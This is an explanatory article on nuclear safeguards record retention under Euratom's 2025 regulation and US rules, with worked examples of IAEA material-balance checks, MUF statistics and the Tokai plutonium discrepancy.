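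US Secretary of State Colin Powell explained the compromise in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), which recommended that the President send the American protocol to the Senate. Member states had long wanted to limit the burden on inspected locations, protect commercial secrets, and give the IAEA only the information it needed, so they kept the declarations general, ruled out systematic verification, and listed what inspectors could do at each type of location. Firms also worried about competition. Germany and Japan had accepted the NPT only after the United States offered to put its own civil plants under safeguards, so that inspections would not put German and Japanese industry at a disadvantage.

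Article 7 adds *managed access*, which lets a state shield sensitive information during a visit, provided that inspectors can still do what is needed to resolve the question. The American measures listed in the analysis sent with Powell's letter include removing sensitive papers from offices and logging off computers before inspectors come in.

Powell's reasons concern the protocol as a whole, and they justify limits on access to records better than they justify the lack of a duty to keep them. A workshop that keeps a dispatch note in its own files reveals no secret to a competitor or a foreign inspector. The burden on firms is a more serious objection, since the protocol covers firms that have never had a nuclear accountant, and someone has to store and index the files. But a production ledger is much simpler than the detailed accounts that a fuel factory keeps, and a firm that makes centrifuge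 rotors needs one anyway to run its business.

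## Euratom's 2025 rule: retention while the material is present, plus five years

Governments that turn the five-year clause into rules for their plants can choose whether to fix the date when the five years start. The United States has left it open, but the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the nuclear counterpart of the European Union, fixed it in 2025. Euratom now requires operators to keep records while the nuclear material is in the plant and for at least five years after it leaves.

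### The clause in American law

The American version is section 75.24 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the 2011 edition, the section was a single sentence in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required licensees to keep their accounting and operating records for at least five years. Like paragraph 53 of the model agreement, it did not state when the five years begin. The two sections before it define those records in nearly the same terms as the agreement.

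In FindLaw's *§ 10.75.24 Retention of records*, last updated in January 2025, the five-year rule is in paragraph (b) and now also binds applicants, certificate holders and anyone who possesses nuclear material outside a facility. The five-year period still has no starting date. A new paragraph (a) requires the plant to keep requests made under certain other sections, and the related documents, until the NRC terminates its licence or until it has no nuclear material left, whichever is later. The government's online text, eCFR's *§ 75.24 Retention of records*, began with the same paragraph (a) in June 2026.

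The two paragraphs set mismatched retention periods. Suppose an American factory makes such a request in 2020 and stores a sealed drum of uranium from 2020 to 2060. It must keep the request and its attachments until at least 2060, but on a literal reading of paragraph (b) it may discard the record of the drum's weight in 2025. Other NRC accounting rules also apply and may require it to keep that record longer. Still, the drafters clearly knew how to link a retention period to the presence of material, and they did so only for the correspondence.

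### What Article 9(2) requires

Article 9(2) of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires operators to keep all records related to nuclear materials "as long as the nuclear materials are present in the installation". They must then keep the records for at least five more years, "unless agreed otherwise".

The regulation applies directly to any person or company that sets up or operates a nuclear installation in the EU, so no national law is needed to impose the duty. If the owner is based outside the EU, the local management has to comply. The rule covers "all records related to nuclear materials", which avoids arguments about whether a calibration sheet is an accounting or an operating record.

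The phrase "the nuclear materials" could mean one batch or everything in the plant. If it means everything, a factory that handled uranium from 1990 to 2050 would have to keep its entire archive until 2055. The one-batch reading seems better because the regulation has a separate term, "closed-down", for an installation from which the operator has removed all nuclear material, and Article 9 doesn't use it.

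In a plant that handles powders, the two readings may differ little in practice. Suppose the factory blends a drum of uranium powder with nine others, ships the finished rods over six years, and feeds the scrap back into the process. Nobody could say exactly when the last of that drum's uranium left. A cautious operator would keep the drum's records until the factory next empties its process lines completely, and for five years after that.

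The words "unless agreed otherwise" allow a shorter period as well as a longer one. They do not name the parties, who are presumably the operator and the European Commission. Article 38 requires everyone to apply Article 9 in conformity with the safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and the model for the agreement that covers the 26 member states without nuclear weapons has a five-year minimum. An agreement under Article 9 could therefore return an operator to the old five-year period, but not to a shorter one.

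The Commission can add details for each installation in *particular safeguard provisions*. These serve much the same purpose as a Facility Attachment, except that the Commission adopts them by a decision addressed to the operator. It must first consult the operator and the member state closely but does not need their consent.

### Fuel received in 2026 and shipped in 2046

Suppose a fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, arrives at a reactor in 2026. It is in the core from 2027 to 2031, cools in the reactor's storage pond, and leaves for another site in 2046. The table compares the earliest year in which the operator may destroy each of four records.

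| Record | Year made | Five years from the making of the record | Article 9(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of the fresh fuel | 2026 | 2031 | 2051 |
| Reactor power data for the last year in the core | 2031 | 2036 | 2051 |
| Annual inventory listing | 2040 | 2045 | 2051 |
| Shipping document | 2046 | 2051 | 2051 |

If the retention period started when the operator made each record, the archive would cover only about the last five years. When the assembly left in 2046, the operator could already have destroyed the receipt and all the power data. Under Article 9(2), the four records expire together, so anyone who investigates the assembly before 2051 can follow it from arrival to departure.

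This matters for the power data, which the operator needs to calculate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel. Article 18 of the regulation requires the operator to report this calculation no later than when the irradiated fuel leaves the reactor's material balance area. If the pond belongs to the same area, the first report of the plutonium may not be due until 2046, ten years after the operator could have discarded the last of the data behind it. The regulation also requires that the records can substantiate every accounting declaration, so a careful operator would keep the data anyway, but Article 9(2) makes keeping them an explicit duty and specifies how long it lasts.

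Euratom's 2025 rule covers calibration histories and error estimates as well as source data, which also settles most of the dispute over paragraph 53 of the model agreement.

The period runs separately at each installation, though, so the reactor operator may destroy its power data after 2051 even if the assembly sits in a store elsewhere until 2100. The store must keep shipping documents for the batches it receives and include source data for each batch in its accounting records, but it need not obtain the reactor's logs or calibrations. If material moves often, the retention periods for its records may therefore expire at one installation after another while the material still exists.

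### The 2005 regulation and the reason for the change

The new regulation replaced the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2005). In the article-by-article explanation in its *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023), the Commission described the new Article 9 as a slight revision of the old Article 7 that clarifies the retention times. It did not explain there what had been unclear, or why the five years should start when the material leaves. The word "clarified" suggests that the Commission did not regard the change as a major new burden.

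The Commission's general case for the revision only hints at why it lengthened the retention period. A review completed in 2022 found that the 2005 regulation had worked but was losing effectiveness as technology and the nuclear sector changed. None of the review's eight lessons mentioned how long operators keep records, though they included better rules for decommissioning and geological disposal. Both involve old material whose early records matter, so they may be the reason for the longer period, but the Commission did not make that connection. It had consulted 85 operators and 23 national authorities, but it did not carry out an impact assessment, and the proposal contains no estimate of what longer archives would cost.

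Other retention rules in the same regulation show that the Commission did not apply the idea everywhere.

| Rule | Who must keep records | Minimum period | Starting event |
|---|---|---|---|
| American section 75.24(b) | Licensees and other holders | 5 years | Not stated |
| Euratom Article 9(2) | Operators of installations | Presence of the material plus 5 years | Departure of the material |
| Euratom Article 27 | Operators who extract or hold ore | 5 years | Not stated |
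| Euratom Article 29 | Parties to a transport contract | 5 years | Not stated |
| Euratom Article 31 | Brokers and agents | 5 years | Expiry of the supply contract |

The European Commission listed Article 31 as unchanged from the 2005 regulation, so the retention period for brokers already started when the contract ended. A broker that arranges a twenty-year supply contract in 2026 must keep its records until 2051, the same year as the reactor in the example. A haulier that moves the fuel in 2026 can reasonably claim that it no longer has to keep its records in 2031. The shorter period matters less for transport because the sending and receiving plants must keep their own shipping documents.

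Waste is a more serious exception. Article 33 requires operators to keep accounting records of material they have declared as retained waste, like the stored sludge discussed earlier, or as conditioned waste, which has been fixed in glass, cement or a similar material. It lists what these records must contain "by way of derogation" from several other articles, including Article 9. Read literally, this sets aside all of Article 9, including its retention rule, and Article 33 has no retention period to replace it. The operator of the sludge would then be subject only to the five-year minimum in the IAEA agreement, which has no specified start date. The derogation could also be read as covering only the contents of the records, which would leave the retention rule in place. The Commission could close the gap left by the literal reading in the particular safeguard provisions or in the guidelines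 that Article 42 requires it to publish.

### When the new rule applies

The regulation entered into force on 6 July 2025, as the European Commission (2025) announced, and Articles 9 to 11 have applied since then. Only the annexes apply later. The new installation questionnaires apply from 16 December 2025, and most of the new reporting forms from 16 October 2028. The matching annexes of the 2005 regulation remain valid until those dates, which is probably why EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still listed that regulation as in force in August 2026.

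Nothing in Article 9 limits the rule to records made after July 2025. If a storage facility has held a container since 2010 and still has the original measurements, it must now keep them until five years after the container leaves. If it threw them away in 2016, someone would have to open the container and measure the contents again to replace them.

### What Articles 9 to 11 add

A record kept for twenty-five years is useful only if it contains enough information to answer questions raised later. Article 11, which covers accounting records, closely follows the model agreement.

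Article 10 lists nine kinds of operating records, compared with four in the American rule, which match the model agreement. The nine include an up-to-date list of items and their locations, the results of quality control on the accounting system, and shipping documents for incoming and outgoing batches.

Operators must also record how they recognised, investigated and resolved any discrepancy in their accounts. Suppose a clerk at the fuel factory finds in 2030 that two drums have each other's labels, and corrects the ledger. The factory must keep the correction under Article 11 and, under Article 10, an account of who noticed the problem, what they checked, and why they decided that the labels were wrong and not the weights. Without that account, an inspector reading the ledger fifteen years later would have trouble telling an honest correction from a cover-up.

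Plants that handle material in bulk must also keep the results of their material balance acceptance tests, which compare the material unaccounted for with the uncertainty that measurement and processing can justify. Twenty years of these results, along with the uncertainty estimates that Article 10 requires separately, would help an inspector find small, persistent biases that annual balances can hide.

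For plutonium, operators must record the isotopic composition and the date to which it refers, if they record these for their own purposes. Without the date, a later inspector couldn't tell whether a lower figure reflected decay or an error, because the isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years. Less than two fifths of the amount measured in 2026 would remain in 2046.

Operators must also show the Commission's inspectors the original operating records; a summary or retyped table is not enough. The Commission can request copies if it gives reasons, subject to rules on secure transmission. It described the provision on copies as new. The provision lets the inspectorate protect an important record before its retention period ends, since a copy in Luxembourg or Brussels would survive a fire or bankruptcy at the plant. Operators must provide electronic records only if they already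 keep them electronically, so a plant with paper logbooks does not have to scan them. However, larger installations must be able to produce an electronic list of inventory items on request.

The new questionnaires require operators of most types of installation to state where inspectors can consult the records, how long they are kept, and what language they are in. An operator of a new installation must answer at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due, so the Commission can object to a short retention period before any records exist. Declarations from before July 2025 stay valid until something in them changes, so some older plants may not answer for years.

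### Material that never leaves

A geological repository is a set of tunnels several hundred metres underground where a state intends to leave spent fuel or other nuclear waste permanently. The European Commission's regulation defines disposal as placing material in an installation "without the intention of retrieval". If the spent fuel never leaves, the five-year period under Article 9(2) never begins. Read literally, the rule then requires the operator to keep all the records forever, unless the parties agree otherwise.

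The IAEA's policy has a similar effect. Spent fuel stays under safeguards after the operator has filled and sealed a repository's tunnels, for as long as the safeguards agreement remains in force, according to *Long-Term Information Management (LTIM) of Safeguards Data at Repositories* (Haddal, 2016), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. But in 2016 there were no clear requirements on which safeguards records to keep for a repository, how long to keep them, or who should keep them.

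Records become more important once material is buried, because inspectors can no longer check the records against it. At a surface store, they can look at a container again or measure its radiation. Once the tunnel is filled with clay or rock, they depend on seals, surveillance, and evidence that nobody has dug a way in, and the records become the main source of information about what is buried there.

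Haddal collected several organizations' views on what information to keep. The IAEA wanted as-built drawings, the inspectors' design checks, accounting records with locations and quantities, and the positions of cameras, seals and radiation monitors. It also wanted information on old mines and local buildings that could hide an undeclared tunnel. Euratom suggested a three-dimensional scan of the entire underground facility.

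A study for the Swedish regulator added the position and contents of each canister, the isotopic composition of the fuel to within 5 per cent, and the reactor operating data for each assembly. The operating data are most at risk under Article 9(2). If the assembly in the earlier example goes to a repository in 2046, the reactor operator may destroy the assembly's power history in 2051, when remeasuring the fuel might already be impractical. The repository operator would have to ask for the data before the canister goes underground, but the regulation does not specifically require this.

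Haddal recommended keeping safeguards records throughout the operating phase, which may last a century or more, and reviewing both the records and the retention periods at least every ten years. After closure, the reviews would continue every five to ten years. This is more practical than a permanent duty to keep everything, because at each review someone has to check whether the files can still be opened and understood. But each review also gives a future manager with a small budget a chance to discard records. It would be sensible to list a few records that no review may discard, such as canister positions, contents and the measurements behind them.

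The study recommended archivists' 3-2-1 rule for the most important records: three copies, in two formats, with one copy off-site. Paper and digital storage fail in different ways, so a second format gives more protection than another copy of the same file. Offices moved files from floppy disks to compact discs and later to online storage, and any file that nobody transferred may now be unreadable. France's waste agency, Andra, planned to print selected information on long-lasting paper every five years, with one copy at the facility and another in the national archives. It has also worked on a sapphire disk that holds 40,000 miniature pages and can be read with only a microscope. Its developers claimed that the disk would last a million years, based on acid tests meant to simulate ageing.

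Deciding how much to keep is harder than choosing a storage medium. French guidelines called for preserving information about high-level waste repositories for five centuries after closure. Andra planned both a reference book of under 200 pages and a detailed set of around 500,000 pages. An international project at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency was developing a similar short summary, called a key information file, to accompany the full archive. A summary is more likely to survive and be read, but it can't resolve a dispute about one canister, which requires the measurement, its date and its uncertainty.

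Haddal's proposals were advice from one laboratory, and according to the study, states might settle on a retention period only when a repository reached the end of its operating phase. In a 2015 presentation on Finland's repository plans, which the study cites, Euratom had asked for knowledge of all buried material to be preserved for "the entire timescale" of disposal projects. The 2025 regulation moves some of the decision about retention earlier, through a questionnaire for geological repositories that includes the retention time. It also adds accounting codes for material that enters or leaves a repository. It sets no special retention period for repositories, so the period for Finland's, as for any other in the EU, has to come from Article 9(2), the operator's declaration and the Commission's provisions for the site.

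Article 9 makes the operator responsible for the archive, but none of these rules names a successor for when the operator no longer exists. Haddal wrote that much information disappears when records pass between organisations, and recommended agreeing on a transfer procedure long before closure, with named records officers and a budget. The study also suggested that the IAEA or Euratom could host a central archive. That would protect the records if any one company failed, but states would have to accept another organisation holding a detailed map of their buried nuclear material.

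## How inspectors check records against a material balance

Inspectors can use an old record if they can connect it to a quantity of nuclear material. They make this connection through the material balance, which compares the amount a plant should hold according to its books with the amount its staff find.

A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide powder, which arrives in cans holding about 2 kg of plutonium each. The plant begins 2020 with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg during the year, ships 790 kg as finished fuel, and finds 108.8 kg when it takes its physical inventory on 31 December.

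### Checking the ledger

Inspectors start with the plant's general ledger, its list of items on hand, and the documents behind the entries, such as shipping papers and measurement results. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) advises operators to point out any changes not yet in the ledger, because the accounts are often a day behind. Otherwise, an inspector might mistake plutonium delivered the day before for undeclared material.

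The inspectors add up the ledger's columns and look for duplicate batch names, since two batches in one material balance area cannot have the same name at the same time. They then pick entries and trace them to the source data. Suppose the ledger lists can 217, received on 4 May, with 2,000 g of plutonium. The scale printout should show about 2,268 g of powder and the laboratory result a plutonium content of 88.2 per cent, which together give 2,000 g. The laboratory's sampling log and the scale's calibration certificate should cover that date, because an error in the scale would make the ledger wrong even if its columns added up correctly.

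Inspectors can also use the operating records as a check. If the production log shows that staff emptied five cans into the mixer on 6 May, the store's records should show five fewer cans that evening.

Inspectors also compare the ledger with the state's reports. Differences of a gram or less may come from rounding, which the state enters on separate lines of the material balance report. If the state reported 2,200 g for can 217, someone has probably miscopied a figure, and the state must correct its report. According to the IAEA, these checks are meant to establish a correct set of data before anyone measures the material.

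### Matching shipments with receipts

Staff at IAEA headquarters match each reported shipment with the receipt that the other party reported. Software can do this if both reports give the same batch name and weight. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Provision of Information to the IAEA* (2016) discourages receivers from merging two deliveries into one batch, because someone then has to work out by hand which shipments the batch contains.

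To keep the two sides' reports comparable, the receiver must first report the shipper's figure, even if its own measurement differs. The receiver enters the shipper/receiver difference later, sometimes years later, dated to when it adjusts its accounts. In the example, the shippers' figures for 2020 add up to 799.3 kg, while the fuel plant measured 800.0 kg. The shipper/receiver difference is therefore −0.7 kg, and the adjusted books show receipts of 800.0 kg.

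The IAEA does not query every mismatch. The statements it sends to states leave out individual imports or exports of 16 g of plutonium or less, although both states must still report them. A state would have to hide at least 500 such transfers to move 8 kg, which is one significant quantity of plutonium.

### The book inventory on the day of the visit

Inspectors next calculate how much plutonium should be in the plant that day. They start from the book inventory they established at their previous visit and update it with the plant's records since then. If the book inventory was 104 kg on 31 March, and the records show 200 kg received and 198 kg shipped by 30 June, the plant should hold 106 kg.

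Each inspection depends on the one before it and on a complete set of records for the period in between. If the shipping documents for May are missing, for example, inspectors can calculate the June inventory only by trusting the ledger they came to check.

### Counting and measuring

For the annual inventory, the plant halts as much material movement as possible and transfers what it can from the process equipment into containers that staff can weigh and sample. Some plutonium stays behind in filters, pipes and glove boxes. The operator estimates this *hold-up* from models of the equipment, with larger errors than for material weighed in containers.

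Inspectors check the list of items against the shelves and select some for measurement. They first sort the inventory into *strata*, which are groups of similar items. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to select from one stratum is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted probability of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to obtain a chosen amount.

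Suppose the closing inventory includes 50 full cans of 2 kg each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them, so D is 4. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the four set β at 0.1 and must select 22 cans. They need eight cans for a 50 per cent chance and three for a 20 per cent chance. The IAEA commonly uses all three levels.

The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise an empty can when they measure it. A thief could instead take 160 g from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg. Each can would then be short by only 8 per cent, which a quick radiation measurement might miss. Inspectors therefore use rapid measurements for most of the cans they select, and weighing and chemical analysis for a few. For the chemical analysis, the plant's staff take a sample of the material while an inspector watches, and the IAEA's laboratories measure it.

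An annual visit would miss most of the plutonium that passes through this plant. About 109 kg is there on 31 December, but the amounts entering and leaving during the year total 1,590 kg. At fuel plants the IAEA therefore also inspects at short notice on randomly chosen dates. The operator declares deliveries and planned shipments, normally every day, and keeps the items on site for an agreed time, usually one to three working days, so that inspectors have a chance to measure them.

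### Testing the difference

The plant can now close its balance for 2020. The equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. For the example,

MUF = (100 + 800 − 790) − 108.8 = 1.2 kg.

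Whether 1.2 kg is a lot depends on how accurately the plant measures. Each of the four terms has its own uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation. Suppose these are 0.10 kg for the opening inventory, 0.35 kg for receipts, 0.33 kg for shipments and 0.10 kg for the closing inventory. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add up:

0.10² + 0.35² + 0.33² + 0.10² ≈ 0.25.

The square root is 0.5 kg, the standard deviation of the MUF, written σMUF. The plant's MUF is 2.4 times as large.

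The usual test assumes that nothing is missing and sets limits around zero, typically two or three standard deviations either way. Measurement error alone would produce a MUF outside the two-sigma limits in about 5 per cent of balances, and outside the three-sigma limits in about 0.3 per cent. The plant's MUF of 1.2 kg is outside the two-sigma limits (±1.0 kg) but inside the three-sigma limits (±1.5 kg). Whether it counts as statistically significant depends on how many false alarms the IAEA will tolerate, which it decides before seeing the result. A significant MUF leads to an investigation but doesn't prove theft.

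Real plants rarely measure this well. The IAEA's expected uncertainties for closing a balance, which date from the 1970s, are 0.5 per cent for plants that make plutonium fuel and 1 per cent for plants that reprocess plutonium. For 800 kg a year, 0.5 per cent gives a standard deviation of 4 kg. A MUF of 1.2 kg would then attract no attention, and even the loss of a significant quantity, 8 kg, would be hard to detect. If the alarm is set at three standard deviations, or 12 kg, that loss would trigger it only about one time in six. This is one reason the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras.

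### An old calibration certificate

In 2026, an inspector reading the 2020 files finds the calibration certificate for the scale the plant used to weigh deliveries. The certificate shows that the scale read 0.1 per cent high. The staff never entered the correction in the accounting software, so the plant had overstated its receipts by 0.8 kg.

| Term | As recorded (kg) | Corrected (kg) |
|---|---|---|
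| Opening physical inventory (PB) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Increases (X) | 800.0 | 799.2 |
| Decreases (Y) | 790.0 | 790.0 |
| Book inventory | 110.0 | 109.2 |
| Closing physical inventory (PE) | 108.8 | 108.8 |
| MUF | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| MUF in standard deviations | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Two thirds of the plutonium recorded as missing never existed, and the remaining third is well within the expected error. The plant should also revise its error estimate for receipts, because the 0.8 kg mistake is more than twice the 0.35 kg it had claimed. Read literally, the five-year clause would have allowed the operator to throw the certificate away in January 2025.

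The inspector also needs to know which scale the plant used for each measurement. The 0.1 per cent error on the certificate explains 0.8 kg of MUF only because the plant weighed deliveries on that scale and everything else on others, and the operating records have to show this. If the plant had used the same scale for deliveries, shipments and both inventories, the error would have applied to every term in the equation and almost cancelled out, changing the MUF by about a gram.

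Such a certificate could also help an operator hide the theft of plutonium. The IAEA lists corrections to the accounts among what it calls *MUF tuners*, entries that an operator can use to bring the MUF to a desired value if nobody checks that they are authentic. The inspector should therefore ask who calibrated the scale, against which reference weights, and whether that firm has its own copy of the certificate. The inspector can also compare the plant's figures with the shippers'. Before the correction, the plant had measured 0.7 kg more than the shippers stated, and after it the plant's figure is 0.1 kg below theirs. This closer agreement is what one would expect if the certificate is genuine.

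### Five years of the same difference

If nobody finds a certificate and the plant reports a MUF of 1.2 kg every year from 2020 to 2024, the *cumulative MUF* is 6.0 kg, or three quarters of a significant quantity. How alarming this is depends on whether the measurement errors in different years are related.

Errors that are unrelated from year to year partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of years. At 0.5 kg a year, it reaches 0.5 × √5, or 1.12 kg, over five years. If the error is the same every year, nothing cancels and the five-year figure is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 kg. Most plants have both kinds of error. If the standard deviation is 0.4 kg for the unrelated part of each year's error and 0.3 kg for the shared part, the two combine to 0.5 kg for a single year, but the five-year figure is √(5 × 0.4² + (5 × 0.3)²), or about 1.75 kg.

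| Errors in different years | Five-year standard deviation (kg) | 6.0 kg in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.12 | 5.4 |
| Partly shared | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| Fully shared | 2.5 | 2.4 |

(The first figure is slightly too high, because each closing inventory is also the next year's opening inventory, and its error drops out of the total.)

If measurement errors are independent from year to year, the chance of a 6.0 kg total is far below one in a million, so something other than measurement error must be responsible. But if the errors are fully shared across years, five years of the same annual totals are no more suspicious than one.

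The annual figures alone cannot show what causes the same discrepancy five years in a row. Identical results suggest a common cause, since unrelated errors would scatter around zero. But a scale that always reads high and an employee who removes the same amount every year would produce the same figures. More years of data would make the average more precise without showing which was the cause.

The calibration and sampling records can separate them because they are independent of the balance. A calibration compares the scale with a weight of known mass, so the result doesn't depend on how much plutonium was in the plant. If the certificates show that a technician adjusted the scale every January against a different set of reference weights, a shared scale error is unlikely and the 6.0 kg needs another explanation. If the laboratory used one reference solution for all five years, an error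 in its stated concentration would affect every result. If the sampling logs show that staff always took samples from the top of an unstirred tank, they would have repeated the same mistake, however good the laboratory was.

These records have to date from the years in question. Testing a scale in 2025 doesn't establish its error in 2020, because someone may have repaired or replaced it since. The IAEA makes its own estimates of how large random and systematic errors usually are, using the differences between operators' and inspectors' measurements over many inspections. These estimates help to choose a row in the table, but they don't show that a particular scale read 0.1 per cent high in a particular year.

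A five-year retention period is too short to guarantee that inspectors can check a five-year total against the original records. The last of the five balances closes on 31 December 2024, and the state's report on it is due at the end of January 2025. By then, on the literal reading of the clause, the operator may already have discarded the calibrations from January 2020. An analyst examining ten years of balances would have the totals for all ten years but the measurement records for only the last five.

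The IAEA guide on providing information describes two unnamed plants where the cumulative material unaccounted for (MUF) kept growing. At a fuel fabrication plant, it rose with every balance, and the state and the IAEA examined the contribution of each measurement point until they found and removed the bias. At a plant that processed highly enriched uranium, the cumulative MUF stayed positive for several years instead of varying around zero. The operator looked for biases, hold-up and unrecorded flows, the national authority audited the accounts, and the IAEA studied process data and laboratory results. A major cause was uranium in waste that the plant had never measured or recorded. Both investigations were much easier than starting from an archive would be, because the plants were still running and the people who kept the records could answer questions.

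### Correcting an earlier year's report

The state now has to correct its report for 2020. According to the IAEA, corrections have no deadline, though the state should make them as soon as it notices the need. The IAEA's half-yearly statement lists each correction with the time that has passed since the original report.

A correction must be made in the same kind of report as the mistake, so a mistake in an inventory change report requires another inventory change report. The correction gives the number of the old report and of the line within it, and repeats all the data for that line, including what has not changed. The IAEA then replaces the old line and keeps its original date. Some states and plants instead date a correction from the day they make it, so the state and the IAEA have to agree on a method. The choice can affect a balance that closed years ago. If the plant dated a 0.8 kg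 reduction in its books to 2026, the 2020 balance would still show 1.2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF), and the 2026 balance would show a false gain.

In the example, the mistake is in the shipper/receiver differences, which change from −0.7 kg to +0.1 kg. The receipts need no correction, because the state reported them at the shippers' figures. The state corrects the differences and then the 2020 material balance report, where the adjusted book inventory falls to 109.2 kg and the MUF to 0.4 kg. Later years need no correction, because each began with a physical inventory that the plant weighed on other scales.

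In an IAEA example, a plant reports a shipment of 100 kg in February 2016, closes its balance that December, and discovers in March 2017 that the shipment was 105 kg. The state corrects the shipment and also lowers the closing physical inventory from 150 kg to 145 kg. The second correction is right if the plant compiled its inventory from the same faulty data. But a physical inventory should be an independent check on the books, so inspectors should ask for evidence before accepting a change that makes the two agree.

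If the operator knows both the cause of a mistake and the right figure, the state should correct the old entry instead of inventing an inventory change to balance the books. One operator forgot to subtract the container weights from the weights of several drums and noticed months later. The national authority discussed the problem with the IAEA, and the operator could submit corrections because the container weights could still be found. Once the source data are gone, an operator may suspect a mistake but have no right figure to replace it with, and the difference stays in the material unaccounted for (MUF).

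### What a new measurement can replace

Some data losses are easy to repair. During one inventory check at a large plant, the IAEA lost almost two days of its own measurements, probably to a computer virus. The inspectors chose a new sample, and the operator brought items out again, partly by hand after the crane system broke down, which exposed staff to more radiation. The inspectors still finished on schedule. They could replace the lost data because all the material was still there and only a few days had passed.

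After several years, inspectors can recover much less. For example, the 2020 calibration certificate may have disappeared, while 15 of the cans delivered that year, holding 30 kg of plutonium in total, are still in the store with unbroken seals. An inspector can weigh these cans on an accurate scale and compare the results with the 2020 printouts. If each printout is about 0.1 per cent too high, the inspector has found the old scale's error and can reasonably apply it to the rest of the year's deliveries, provided the scale did not change between deliveries.

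This works only because the seals provide *continuity of knowledge*, unbroken evidence that shows where the material has been and that nobody has altered it. Without the seals, a can that weighs 2 g less than the weight on its printout could mean that the old scale read high or that someone has opened the can.

Archived samples are another possible source. The plant often keeps part of a sample under IAEA seal in case of a dispute over the first analysis. But it can return that part to the process once the IAEA is satisfied with the result, so most surviving samples are ones whose results were already in doubt. Workers may also find plutonium when they clean or dismantle equipment. Metal plated onto the inside of a fixed pipe may be measurable only when the plant closes, and it could account for material unaccounted for (MUF) that had gone unexplained for decades.

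Nobody can re-measure the powder that became fuel and went into a reactor in 2021, or the liquid the plant discharged in 2020. The original records contain the only direct measurements of these materials, and at this plant those records cover most of the plutonium.

### What a small MUF can hide

A small MUF means that the books and the declared inventory agree, but both can be wrong. Suppose someone takes 2 kg from a can, refills it with a harmless powder of the same weight, and leaves the records alone. The plant still lists the can at 2 kg, so the closing inventory stays at 108.8 kg and the MUF does not change. The IAEA calls this *diversion into D*. Here D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors', not the D in the sampling formula. Inspectors will find the diversion only if they measure that can. The IAEA therefore also calculates the balance from its own measurements.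 If these put the closing inventory at 106.8 kg, the inspectors' estimate of the MUF is 2 kg higher than the operator's.

A thief can also remove plutonium and change the books to match. If the plant records 1 kg more waste than it produced, the decreases rise from 790 kg to 791 kg and the MUF falls from 1.2 kg to 0.2 kg. Waste is convenient for this because it is hard to measure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25 per cent when closing a balance at a waste store, compared with 0.5 per cent at a plant that makes plutonium fuel. Inspectors can compare the entry with the operating records, which should show which process produced the waste and how much it produced, unless the operator has falsified those too.

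If a plant never measures its waste and records whatever material is missing as waste, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is always zero, even if nobody intends to deceive. The figure is then uninformative, and an inspector has to check the source data to see that the waste entry isn't based on a measurement.

Undeclared plutonium does not affect the MUF if it stays out of both the books and the inventory. If the plant processed an extra 10 kg at night and shipped all of it, every term in the equation would be the same. The night shift would still have used electricity and worn out equipment, so an inspector might find traces of it in the operating records but would find none in the balance.

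## Tokai reprocessing plant: plutonium differences accumulated over 25 years

Japan's largest known plutonium discrepancy built up over twenty-five years at the Tokai plant, north of Tokyo. On 28 January 2003, the science ministry reported the 206 kg difference to the country's Atomic Energy Commission. The plant reprocessed spent reactor fuel by dissolving it and separating the plutonium from the uranium and waste. Since 1977 it had processed 1,003 tons of fuel and extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

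*Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (The Japan Times, 2003) reported that the ministry denied anyone had illicitly removed plutonium. But 206 kg is more than 25 significant quantities, and a news agency report in Dawn opened by saying that enough plutonium for 25 nuclear bombs was unaccounted for. By 1 April the ministry had explained 147 kg of the difference, leaving 59 kg unexplained.

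### A calculation compared with a measurement

Both the shipper and the receiver measured the uranium in the drum sent to the fuel factory. A power station can't weigh and sample the plutonium in its spent fuel, because the plutonium is inside solid, intensely radioactive rods. Instead, it uses a computer program called a *burnup code* to calculate from reactor data how much plutonium has formed. The reprocessing plant makes the first accurate measurement after it has dissolved the fuel and collected the liquid in its input tank.

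*核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper on the plant's accounting from Japan's science ministry, MEXT, defines the shipper/receiver difference at Tokai as the calculated amount of plutonium minus the measured amount. For example, if a power station calculates that a batch of fuel contains 10 kg of plutonium and the plant measures 9.7 kg in the tank, the difference is 0.3 kg. The 206 kg was the sum of these differences from the start of operations to the end of September 2002.

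The code may have overestimated how much plutonium had formed, so some of the missing 0.3 kg may never have existed. Some may have decayed while the fuel was in storage. The rest may have left the process before reaching the input tank. When staff cut up the fuel rods and dissolved the fuel, a little plutonium stuck to the empty metal tubes, called *hulls*. Filters then caught particles that had not dissolved, and washing the filters sent those particles to the liquid waste tanks as sludge.

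None of this is material unaccounted for (MUF). Once the plant has entered the 0.3 kg as a shipper/receiver difference, its books show receipts of 9.7 kg, and any MUF comes from what happens to that amount afterwards. The plant could therefore have a MUF close to zero every year while its shipper/receiver difference keeps growing. The tables of Japan's plutonium figures for 2004 in *Data*, published by the anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), also have separate lines for waste transfers, decay and MUF, and the fuel fabrication facility has another for its shipper/receiver difference.

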